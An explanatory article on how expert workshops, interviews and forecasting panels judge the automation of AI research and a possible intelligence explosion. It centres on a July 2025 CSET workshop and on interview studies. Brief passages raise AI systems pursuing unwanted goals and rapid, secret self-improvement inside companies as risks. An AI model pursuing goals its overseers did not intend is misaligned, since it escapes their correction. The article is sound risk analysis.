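# Expert elicitation workshops on the automation of AI research and development: how they are run and how far to trust them

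## What is being forecast, and why experts are asked

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, often as probabilities, on a matter where data are lacking. For the future of AI research, researchers, forecasters and policy specialists attend a workshop, sit for an interview or submit forecasts. They judge how much of the work of building AI systems AI will take over, and whether progress will then speed up. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in the mid-1960s of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve their successors. OpenAI now aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025.

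AI research automation means any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D), up to AI doing all of it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a range from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every step. Someone who says the automation of AI research is well under way and someone who says it is decades off can both be right, because they may be referring to different parts of this range.

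### Four claims

Much of the confusion goes away once four claims stand apart:

1. AI helps with research tasks.
2. AI does all of them.
3. Progress in AI then accelerates.
4. The wider world changes as a result.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps with AI research and development. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). It is less clear how much time this saves, because the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does.

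Full automation, the point at which AI systems drive the whole process, is a much larger claim, and how much larger depends on what counts as AI research. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better hardware. Owen (2024), who interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, left out chip design. A forecaster could give dates many years apart for the two definitions without changing their view of AI.

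Full automation of AI research would not necessarily accelerate progress. The argument that it would rests on the size of the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research for roughly what today's systems cost to run, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The AI workforce would then build better AI, which would enlarge the workforce again. But easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, and some steps take time (a large training run can last three months or more). If these constraints outweigh the gains from a larger workforce, progress will slow even with AI doing all the research. Acceleration could also begin earlier, while people still do part of the work. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which years of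 advances take months or less.

Automating AI research does not by itself imply effects on the wider world, because an AI system that is superb at AI research may be mediocre at running a factory. Toner and colleagues link the dispute over these effects to sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and to how much a field depends on trial and error in the physical world, where each experiment has to wait for the last. If sample efficiency is poor and experiments are slow, a company could fully automate its own research and outsiders might notice little for some time.

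Treating the claims as one distorts the probabilities. In an invented example, an expert gives full automation by a certain date a 60% chance, acceleration a 50% chance if full automation happens, and large outside effects a 50% chance if both happen. The last two are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of one event given that another has occurred. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. A newspaper that reported "expert sees 60% chance of AI takeoff" would overstate the expert's view by a factor of four.

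### One research project, partly and fully automated

AI models that make predictions from tables, such as clinical or financial records, get worse without warning when new records stop resembling the examples they were given. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three co-authors wanted an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, and that works without the right answers to the predictions.

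The idea in such a project is a guess about which signals inside the model might reveal the fall in accuracy. Designing the experiment means choosing datasets, harmful and harmless changes to them, and existing alarms to compare against. Researchers then write the code, rent processors, and keep the runs from crashing. Finally, they analyze the results and decide whether to start over.

Owen's interviewees thought that coding, debugging and monitoring training runs would be comparatively easy to automate, and that setting research direction and interpreting results would be hard. They were unsure about detailed planning.

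Under partial automation, Nguyen's team would still come up with the idea, design the experiments and analyze the results, but an AI agent (a system that works through many steps by itself) would write the code and run the experiments. If those two steps had taken half of the team's hours and now took none, the project would finish in half the time. Even an agent that codes a thousand times faster than a person could not speed the project up more than that while the rest of the work goes at human speed. But hours are only a rough guide to how much each step matters. According to Owen's interviewees, new ideas take up relatively little of a researcher's time, yet a project's productivity depends on them.

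In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) handed nearly all the work to agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, giving them Nguyen's question and one from another paper not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments, and the original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did the engineering well but the research badly. The agent working on Nguyen's question worked out that a missing directory was repeatedly crashing four rented machines, and fixed the problem. But it discarded six approaches within its first fourteen hours, never went back to look for a better one, and wrote a paper arguing that the desired kind of alarm could not work. Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6, and the paper on the other question got a 2.

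Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way in a rerun of Nguyen's problem, which slightly strengthens the finding, though newer models may do better.

Even a successful paper would have fallen short of full automation, because people had supplied the question. In a fully automated company, AI would also choose the problem, decide how many processors to give it relative to other projects, and judge whether to use the result in the next model. Toner and colleagues placed this kind of direction-setting highest in their ranking of research skills, and knew of no benchmark (a standard test) that measured it.

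### Why ask anyone?

A good forecast usually starts with the record of similar cases, such as how often comparable projects ran late or comparable drugs failed. Full automation of AI research has no such record, because no field of research has ever been fully automated. Even the nearest comparisons are very different. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at full automation, today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

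Economists have general methods for predicting which jobs technology will take over. They rate tasks by the skills they require, or match descriptions of tasks to patents. Owen's review finds that, across the whole economy, such ratings explain only perhaps 1 to 10% of later changes in hiring and wages. Economists also didn't design these methods to predict when AI could do half the work, measured in hours, of building a leading language model.

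A few companies hold the evidence that would help most. It includes how a developer divides its research budget between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers, and what share of its research advances came from AI. Companies publish some of this, but inconsistently. Toner and colleagues give three reasons: firms have little incentive to collect the figures, the figures may help a competitor, and a firm looking for investors may prefer to release the ones that suit its story. Inviting company researchers to a workshop partly fills the gap, but employees can't disclose everything, and what they do say is hard to check.

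Mathematical models also exist, but they still require judgement. The main ones depend on a quantity called the returns to research effort, written *r*, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the rising difficulty of new discoveries after full automation. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds a steady pace if it is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels and there were no other constraints, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

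That dramatic result depends on a number estimated from limited data and on the assumption that nothing else got in the way. Whether computing power gets in the way depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody has settled this question, though small experiments do sometimes predict what happens at large scale. Anyone who builds a model has to choose a value for each of these inputs, so models also rely on expert opinion, often less visibly than workshops do.

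### Five ways of asking

Organisers have put these questions to experts in several formats, and the formats yield different kinds of answer.

| Format | Who talks to whom | Do organisers collect numbers? | Can anyone score the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Participants talk to one another | Sometimes | Only if participants record forecasts with dates |
| Interview study | Each expert talks to a researcher, alone | Seldom as probabilities | Rarely |
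| Repeated panel | Members answer the organisers at intervals; some panels let them see one another's answers | Yes | Yes, as questions fall due |
| Forecasting tournament | Competitors answer the organisers, and some also argue in teams | Yes | Yes, that is the point of it |
| One-off survey | Nobody talks to anybody | Usually | In principle, often decades later |

Interviews let experts explain their reasoning at length. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and sorted their answers into categories. But people interviewed separately can't challenge each other's weak arguments. Workshop participants can, though they may also feel pressure to agree with whoever sounds most confident. Some panels try to avoid that pressure while still letting experts respond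 to each other, by circulating answers anonymously and asking again, as in the older Delphi method.

One-off surveys reach far more people but collect less information from each. Owen cites one by Katja Grace and colleagues in which over half of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that machines could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. Individual answers ranged from years to centuries, and the results changed with the wording of the question. Surveys like this give no chance to ask respondents with extreme answers how they understood the question.

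### Probabilities and how to score them

An expert who gives full automation by 2030 a 30% chance expects it about as strongly as drawing a red ball from a bag of three red balls and seven white ones. The figure is a measure of the expert's expectation, not of how often such things have happened. Two people can look at the same evidence and give different figures, and a single outcome will seldom prove either of them wrong, because an event with a 30% chance happens fairly often.

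Probability forecasts are easier to judge against many outcomes than against one. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen.

The Brier score grades a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Kirgis and colleagues supply a real case. Before their experiment twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept" from the original authors. The median answer was 30%, one person said 95%, and the authors rejected both papers:

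- Forecast of 30%: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09
- Forecast of 95%: (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so the 95% forecast did far worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and 0.30 if they report 0% to sound decisive.

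A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. Suppose 50 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Suppose another forecaster gave half of the events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and 45 of the first group and 5 of the second happened. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has an average Brier score of 0.09 rather than 0.25, where lower is better.

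Forecasts can be scored only if someone can judge what happened. The same twelve collaborators also gave a median 60% chance that the agents would meet a "moderate" bar, which an agent could reach by answering the question in a novel and defensible way or by impressing the reviewer. The reviewers liked the literature searches and found minor results of interest, but no real answer to either question. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this met the bar, and a 60% forecast would score 0.36 if it did not and 0.16 if it did. Even the forecasting question with a clear outcome had a flaw, because one of the forecasters, David Africa, also wrote one of the two reviews that settled it.

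### Mapping arguments and estimating probabilities

A workshop can map the arguments by identifying the positions, the assumptions each one needs, and the cruxes (questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute). It can also estimate how likely something is. The CSET workshop mapped the arguments and published no probabilities. Organisers may want both from the same two days, but success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

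A map of the disagreement is good if people on each side recognise their own position in it, if it leaves out no serious argument, and if it separates real disagreements from cases where two people meant different things by "automation". Calibration doesn't matter here, and neither does the number of people holding each view, because one able defender can represent an unpopular view as well as ten could. An estimate should be judged by how the organisers chose the forecasters and combined their answers, whether those answers were independent, and above all how the same people or the same method have scored on questions that have already been resolved.

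The survey by Kirgis and colleagues allows a small test of both. Seven of the twelve forecasters named weak creativity and judgement as the likeliest cause of failure, which is close to what the reviewers later criticised. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about specific mishaps expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. In fact, the agents got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the surrounding software, which the team patched. A forecaster could therefore score a respectable 0.09 while being wrong about what the agents could do.

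Readers can mistake a description of experts' views for a probability estimate. Toner and colleagues report broad agreement among participants that an intelligence explosion is possible, but someone could agree with that whether they put the chance at 2% or 70%. Field and colleagues report that 20 of their 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That 80% is the share of interviewees who held this view, not the probability of any outcome.

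## A closed-door workshop in practice: CSET, July 2025

CSET held a closed-door workshop over a day and a half in July 2025 for leading AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They came from frontier AI companies (the firms building the most advanced models), government, academia and civil society. Helen Toner, one of the organisers, described the workshop in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said the organisers wanted to take the idea of self-improving AI beyond Silicon Valley, and to work out why informed people disagree about it and what evidence might help.

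Participants had to understand how AI contributes to AI research, think through the possible trajectories, identify indicators that would distinguish them, and consider which policies might make sense.

The first session opened with presentations by people already using AI in their research. Four participants argued so fiercely that they continued through the first coffee break: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon produces superhuman AI. Kapoor, of Princeton, co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did.

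Carlini kept pressing the others to name the first future event on which their predictions differed, but they couldn't find a strong disagreement about the next few years. He, Larsen, Kapoor and three co-authors described this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, though Carlini also drew on conversations at other events. Toner called the result "kind of a bummer". If both sides expect the same things over the next few years, there will be little early evidence of which side is right.

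The participants also listed many possible indicators and ranked them. Toner and colleagues published fourteen and marked some as especially valuable or especially easy to collect. Three got both marks: the length of task that AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and the impressions of researchers inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues don't explain how the ranking worked or whether they based their marks on it, so readers can't tell how strongly the participants favored each indicator.

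### The five takeaways

The workshop report appeared in January 2026. Its five takeaways have quite different kinds of support.

| Takeaway | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Increasingly automated AI research is a potential source of major strategic surprise. Experts disagree on the likelihood, but research could become highly automated, progress could accelerate dramatically, and the resulting systems could pose extreme risks. This warrants preparatory action now. | Broad agreement that such scenarios are possible and warrant preparation. A wide split on how likely they are and how they rank among the risks from AI. |
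| 2. Frontier AI companies already use AI to accelerate their research, and use it more as models improve. They often use new models internally before releasing them. | Anecdotes from the room, other private conversations, and the companies' own publications. |
| 3. Experts differ on how rapid and impactful automation will be, and have no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. New data may not settle the matter, because the views rest on different assumptions. It may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. | A split among participants. The authors present the difficulty of settling it with data as a key finding of the workshop. |
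| 4. Better access to indicators would be valuable. Existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring, understanding and forecasting automation. | Agreement among participants. |
| 5. Well-designed transparency efforts could improve access to evidence, which now depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Recent transparency laws don't focus on these indicators, and policymakers have a range of options. | General support for more transparency. A split on whether to make it mandatory, and on what companies should tell the public rather than only the government. |

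Participants' views on acceleration varied more than the report suggests. Toner and colleagues describe two clusters among the participants "with strong views". Some expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and others expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in key areas. They don't say how many people were in each cluster or had no strong view. Toner seems to fit neither cluster, since she told the podcast's hosts that by default she expects something close to a plateau above human level. She also finds it useful to ask separately how long the lead-up to rapid progress lasts, how steep the rise is, and how high the ceiling is, a distinction the report doesn't include. She separates them because someone could expect a steep rise to a low ceiling.

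### What closed doors allow

The claim that companies already use AI to speed up their research depends heavily on what people said in private. A "highly successful" machine learning researcher told the workshop that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and is scored. That was far more than he could have made by himself. Toner and colleagues add some public evidence, including Anthropic's statement that certain problems that used to take its security engineers 10 to 15 minutes of manual scanning now take a third of the time.

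These stories are decent evidence that researchers use the tools and find them helpful, but poor evidence of how much faster research is going. For example, if the researcher's well-chosen tasks had made up a tenth of his work and now took a quarter of the time, his whole workload would take 92.5% as long as before, a speed-up of about 8%. The anecdote about the thousand environments doesn't include how many were any good. Toner and colleagues warn that subjective impressions sometimes mislead, and they cite an experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers down.

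The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, so nobody outside the room can follow up. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's employer, or who else attended. Chatham House, the London institute that gave the rule its name, presents it as a way to create trust. Groups also learn more candid information this way, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to events at the research institute Resources for the Future.

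Candour matters here because companies hold so much of the evidence. An employee who would need a lawyer's approval to publish a figure can still tell a closed workshop roughly how he spends his day. Some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure laws could give legal teams more say over what companies share. The same concern is a reason to prefer a closed workshop to a public hearing.

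Because the researcher is anonymous, readers can't ask him which tasks he chose or allow for his stake in his employer's success. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations "confirm" that the heavy use of AI is real and not marketing hype. That may well be so for the people who took part, but everyone else has to trust the authors' judgement of unnamed speakers. An anonymous employee has less reason to boast than a press office does, although he may sincerely believe the company's story. Anthropic's later figure for AI-written code makes the takeaway easier to believe, but it also comes from a company.

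### How talk became text

Fourteen people signed the report, six of whom were co-organisers, lead drafters or both. The authors thank six other participants who "contributed greatly" to the discussion but could not join in the writing, including Carlini and Kapoor. Two of the report's three figures show ways that research could continue to depend on people. They are adapted from diagrams that Kapoor posted on LinkedIn in September 2025, after the workshop.

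"Unable" may mean only that Kapoor was busy, and there is no sign that he objected to anything. Still, Toner and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* as examples of the two camps. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, signed the report, but neither Kapoor nor his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology* did. The report does include sceptical arguments. Besides Kapoor's diagrams, it cites an essay by Steve Newman, one of the six with an asterisk, to support the argument that the tasks AI is now taking over are unusually easy to define and check. Readers can't know whether Kapoor would have worded the takeaways the same way.

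The *Common Ground* essay in Asterisk is a partial check, because Kapoor did sign it. He agreed that rapid, secret improvement of AI would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. He also agreed that governments should require developers to be transparent about their safety measures, which is firmer than anything the workshop settled on. But he and his co-author Arvind Narayanan expect self-improvement to run into bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data. Kapoor could therefore sign the essay while thinking that a secret intelligence explosion, though terrible, probably won't happen.

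The report includes material from after the July workshop. It mentions OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher, which Sam Altman announced in October, and a benchmark that OpenAI released after the workshop. Reviewers also shaped the text. Toner recalled that a couple of them, who were new to the subject, asked about a study in which 95% of companies' AI pilots failed and another in which AI slowed people down. In response, the authors explained that researchers at AI companies are unusually well placed to benefit from AI, since they know its strengths and can build tools around them. The explanation is sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the workshop participants discussed it.

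The US National Academies publish workshop proceedings, which report individual participants' opinions without endorsing them, separately from consensus studies, in which a committee of experts deliberates and issues its own findings. CSET's report has elements of both. Some sentences describe what participants thought and others what "we" propose, and it is often unclear whose conclusions the takeaways are.

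This ambiguity caused trouble as soon as the press covered the report. In their summary, Toner and colleagues write that "some observers" see companies' growing use of AI as evidence that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Axios' *AI could soon improve on its own* (2026), based on exclusive early access, attributed the first view to CSET's researchers and left out the second.

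### The missing numbers

Toner and colleagues give no attendance count, no vote tallies and no probabilities, and they don't explain how a participant could register dissent.

Without an attendance count, words like "several" are hard to interpret. Several attendees emphasised the risk that AI systems might pursue unwanted goals, which would be a major theme in a group of twelve but might be the concern of only one small faction in a group of sixty. The author list and acknowledgements name twenty people in total, who may be nearly all of the attendees or only half.

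Without vote tallies, readers also can't tell what "broad consensus" means. It could mean that all but one participant agreed, that two-thirds did, or that the organisers sensed agreement after the doubters had stopped talking. If nobody took a vote, even the organisers may not know which it was.

Without probabilities, nobody can score the workshop's accuracy. Its findings are consistent with an intelligence explosion, which participants agreed was possible, and with progress levelling off, since they reached no consensus that it would accelerate. It is also impossible to tell whether a day and a half of argument changed people's minds, because that would take estimates from before and after.

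The missing dissent procedure matters most for participants who did not help write the report. A participant who disagreed with a takeaway may have had the chance to object to a draft, or may have first read the takeaway in January. Silence is better evidence of agreement if the participant saw a draft.

The Chatham House Rule explains little of this. It prevents organisers from publishing a full list of names, but they can still publish a head count, a tally, a set of anonymous probabilities or an unsigned dissent. The only real risk is in a breakdown by employer, which could identify someone who was their company's only attendee.

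A better defence of leaving out the votes is that the organisers chose people to represent a range of views, so a tally would partly reflect whom they invited. This is a good reason to be wary of counts, but it applies just as much to the phrase "broad consensus", which also describes how many participants agreed, only without giving a number.

### From "possible" to "prepare now"

The report's most consequential claim is that an intelligence explosion is possible and therefore warrants preparatory action now. The conclusion does not follow from possibility alone. Plenty of disasters are possible, and governments can't prepare for all of them. A measure is worth its cost, in the simplest version of the reasoning, if

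*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of that loss that the measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's cost. The participants agreed that *p* is above zero, but disagreed widely about how far above, and about how the danger ranks among other risks from AI, which depends on both *p* and *L*.

The most likely reason the participants still agreed on preparing is that they had cheap measures in mind. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's hub for evaluating AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would cost $1 trillion and that a year of this funding would prevent 1% of the loss, or $10 billion. The money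 would be well spent if the probability of such an explosion were above 0.84%. Someone who puts it at 2% and someone who puts it at 70% should both support the funding. If a measure with the same effect cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and they would disagree.

Agreement on "preparatory action" is therefore believable for cheap measures, but we can infer very little from it about expensive ones. Toner and colleagues discuss both kinds. They describe societal resilience against cyberattacks and emergency plans for sudden jumps in capability as "low-regret", but they also raise the possibility of restricting rivals' access to computing power. They don't estimate the cost of any of these measures, and they acknowledge that the discussions did not settle on strong policy recommendations. The participants broadly agreed on preparation in general, but not on any particular measure.

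The report gives a separate argument for acting now. If acceleration could begin in secret inside a company, and the evidence might not reveal it in advance, a government that waits for proof may get it too late. This is a serious point, and the failed search for near-term disagreements supports it. But the argument would apply equally well in any year, and no number of uneventful years would refute it. It therefore justifies measures a government can sustain indefinitely, but gives much weaker support to drastic ones. Waiting also has some value, since later evidence may show which measures would work.

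IFP argues that near-term measures should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have little downside or clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely. The measures also should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. IFP notes that slower AI progress could delay medical and economic advances. It also sees a risk in doing nothing, because if harms appear and no plan exists, frightened politicians may adopt crude measures such as a ban on data centres.

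Saif Khan, one of the six with an asterisk on the CSET report, is a fellow at IFP, so the IFP piece develops the workshop's argument more than it independently supports it. It is also more careful about what preparation involves. IFP wants the government to work out in advance which risk levels would justify moving researchers and computing power away from automated AI research, but says it doesn't think the present situation justifies doing so. A sceptic could accept that kind of planning without giving up much. Tighter controls on chip-making equipment, which IFP also recommends, would be harder to justify to someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 2%, unless they already wanted the controls for other reasons.

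## Who takes part, and whose views are missing

Field and colleagues were more open about recruitment than CSET was. They invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 agreed.

### How organisers find experts

The team found seven of the 25 participants through publications. It searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", then wrote to people who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had argued for or against an intelligence explosion. This method finds critics as well as believers, but it probably misses researchers who consider the idea too silly to write about.

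Another eight came from workshops at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. One workshop was called "Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision". People at such events know the current methods well, but their choice to work on these methods suggests they expect them to succeed.

The last ten interviewees came through professional contacts and referrals. Some contacts came from MATS, a programme for AI alignment researchers that also funded the study. Personal contacts help reach company employees who might ignore an email from a stranger, but people tend to recommend others they know. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them.

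A little evidence from another field suggests that how experts are recruited does not affect how well they answer. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared 76 participants in an exercise on natural resource management and found no clear difference in accuracy or calibration between those who came through an advertisement, a conference, a recommendation or professional networks. The groups were small, however (only seven people answered the advertisement). A recruitment route could also skew the balance of views by supplying competent people who mostly take one side of a dispute.

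The 157 people who were invited to the Field interviews but did not take part are a bigger worry, because their views could change the finding that 20 of the 25 interviewees (80%) put automated AI research among the gravest risks. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 agreed, to 97%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but if the 157 were half as likely as the interviewees to hold this view, the share would fall from 80% to about 45%.

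It is unclear how the views of those who didn't take part would have changed the result. Sceptics may not want to spend an hour on what they regard as science fiction, while company researchers may find it plausible but worry about what their employer would think. Field and colleagues don't break down the invitations by employer or recruitment route, so readers can't see which groups refused most often. They acknowledge that the sample was not random and don't claim a consensus among AI researchers.

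Surveys can deal better with participation bias. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues evaluated this bias among the published researchers they approached, 2,778 of whom answered. An interview study could do something similar with little effort by publishing response rates for each type of employer and emailing one short question to everyone who declines.

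### The 25 interviews

Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, which Field and colleagues define as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five interviewees came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and had 14 core questions, with follow-ups where needed. They covered how AI would speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were. An early question asked whether the interviewee had read *AI 2027*, and the interviewer summarised the scenario for anyone who hadn't. In that scenario, automated research leads to superintelligence within a year. Having just thought about it may have made the danger seem more vivid when interviewees went on to compare automated research with other risks.

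Field worked alone to sort the answers into themes. For the charts of interviewees' positions, Anthropic's model Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and put each person into a category, or none if the position was unclear. The study has no measure of how often two independent readers would have agreed. The sample prompt also told Claude what type of organisation the interviewee worked for, though this label would have been easy to remove. Including it could bias the comparison between companies and universities, because a coder who knows where someone works may read an ambiguous answer as the one people there usually give.

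Twenty of the 25 people called automation one of the most serious risks, but 16 of the transcripts contain scepticism about explosive growth. At least 11 of those 20 must therefore have doubted some part of the argument for an explosion. Like Kapoor, they may consider an explosion dangerous but unlikely.

Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In their results section, however, only 20 people clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, also gives the shares as half for internal use and a fifth for public release. Even counting all six mixed answers as internal use brings the total to only 16, so the detailed figures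 are safer to rely on.

Those who expected secrecy mostly thought companies would not want to help competitors, or would need their limited computing power for their own research. Those who expected release pointed to investors and the need for revenue.

Minority views can also disappear when someone retells a study. The paper records that two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself. Field later wrote in an essay that the interviewees "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible." The two were a small minority, but researchers who dismiss the premise are also among the people least likely to accept an invitation to such a study.

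The interviewees disagreed most visibly about whether there is a clear path to automating AI research. Field counts 12 of the 21 who addressed this as expecting existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

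### Earlier interviews on bottlenecks

Owen found a similar range of opinion in 2024 among eight interviewees, whom he recruited through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one of these called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% extremely optimistic. The other four were in between. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested two years later already did much of what the first two had described.

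Owen's interviewees named five obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Unreliable agents could save little time if people had to check all of the agents' work. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a summary of the study, quotes a participant who wondered what to conclude when an agent reports that a new method has failed, since the method might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake.

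In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former company researchers about a later stage of automation for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They asked the researchers to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. This would give the company 900 times as much intellectual labour, but the researchers guessed that overall progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

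The main reason was that experiments take time and computing power. Small experiments would speed up most, because much of the work is writing the code. But small-scale results don't always carry over to larger scales. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which worked for GPT-3, might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

All five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought describes their views as most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress. This makes their emphasis on computing power more convincing, because the need for it is one of the best arguments against a very rapid intelligence explosion.

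The two studies point to different bottlenecks, but they asked different questions. Owen asked what prevents AI from doing the work, so his interviewees talked mostly about AI's weaknesses. Leibowich and his co-authors assumed that AI could do all of it, which left computing power as the obvious constraint. Both kinds of answer came up in the 2025 interviews, where 11 people mentioned computing power and 15 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out. The agreement is reassuring, but all three studies relied partly on personal contacts, and because the participants are anonymous, readers can't tell whether some took part in more than one.

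### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Seven company researchers and nine academics are too few to establish how large the gap is. A much bigger panel showed hardly any gap between industry and academia. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

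This is a good reason not to assume that everyone who works in industry is an optimist, but it does not refute the split that Field and colleagues found. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at five leading AI companies, so the other 56 could easily have masked any difference specific to those 20. The questions in these first surveys also covered topics such as electricity use and AI at work, not the path to automated AI research.

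If researchers at the leading companies do see things differently, one possible reason is direct experience. They use new systems before the public does, and one interviewee described watching successive arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. If this is the explanation, academics should move towards the company view once they can use the same systems, and company researchers should forecast the next year's results better than academics do.

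Self-selection would produce the same gap even if people learned nothing from working at AI companies, because those who believe in the technology are more likely to join companies that build it. To test this, researchers would have to record PhD students' forecasts before they take jobs, then follow both those who join AI companies and those who stay in academia. Any gap between the two groups in those first forecasts could not come from what they later saw at work.

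The effect of commercial interest on people's views is harder to isolate, because those who own shares in a company are usually also those who see its unreleased systems. The best comparison would be between them and contractors or visiting researchers who use the same systems but own no shares. Anonymous interviews don't solve the problem, since someone whose savings depend on rapid progress may sincerely come to believe that progress will be rapid.

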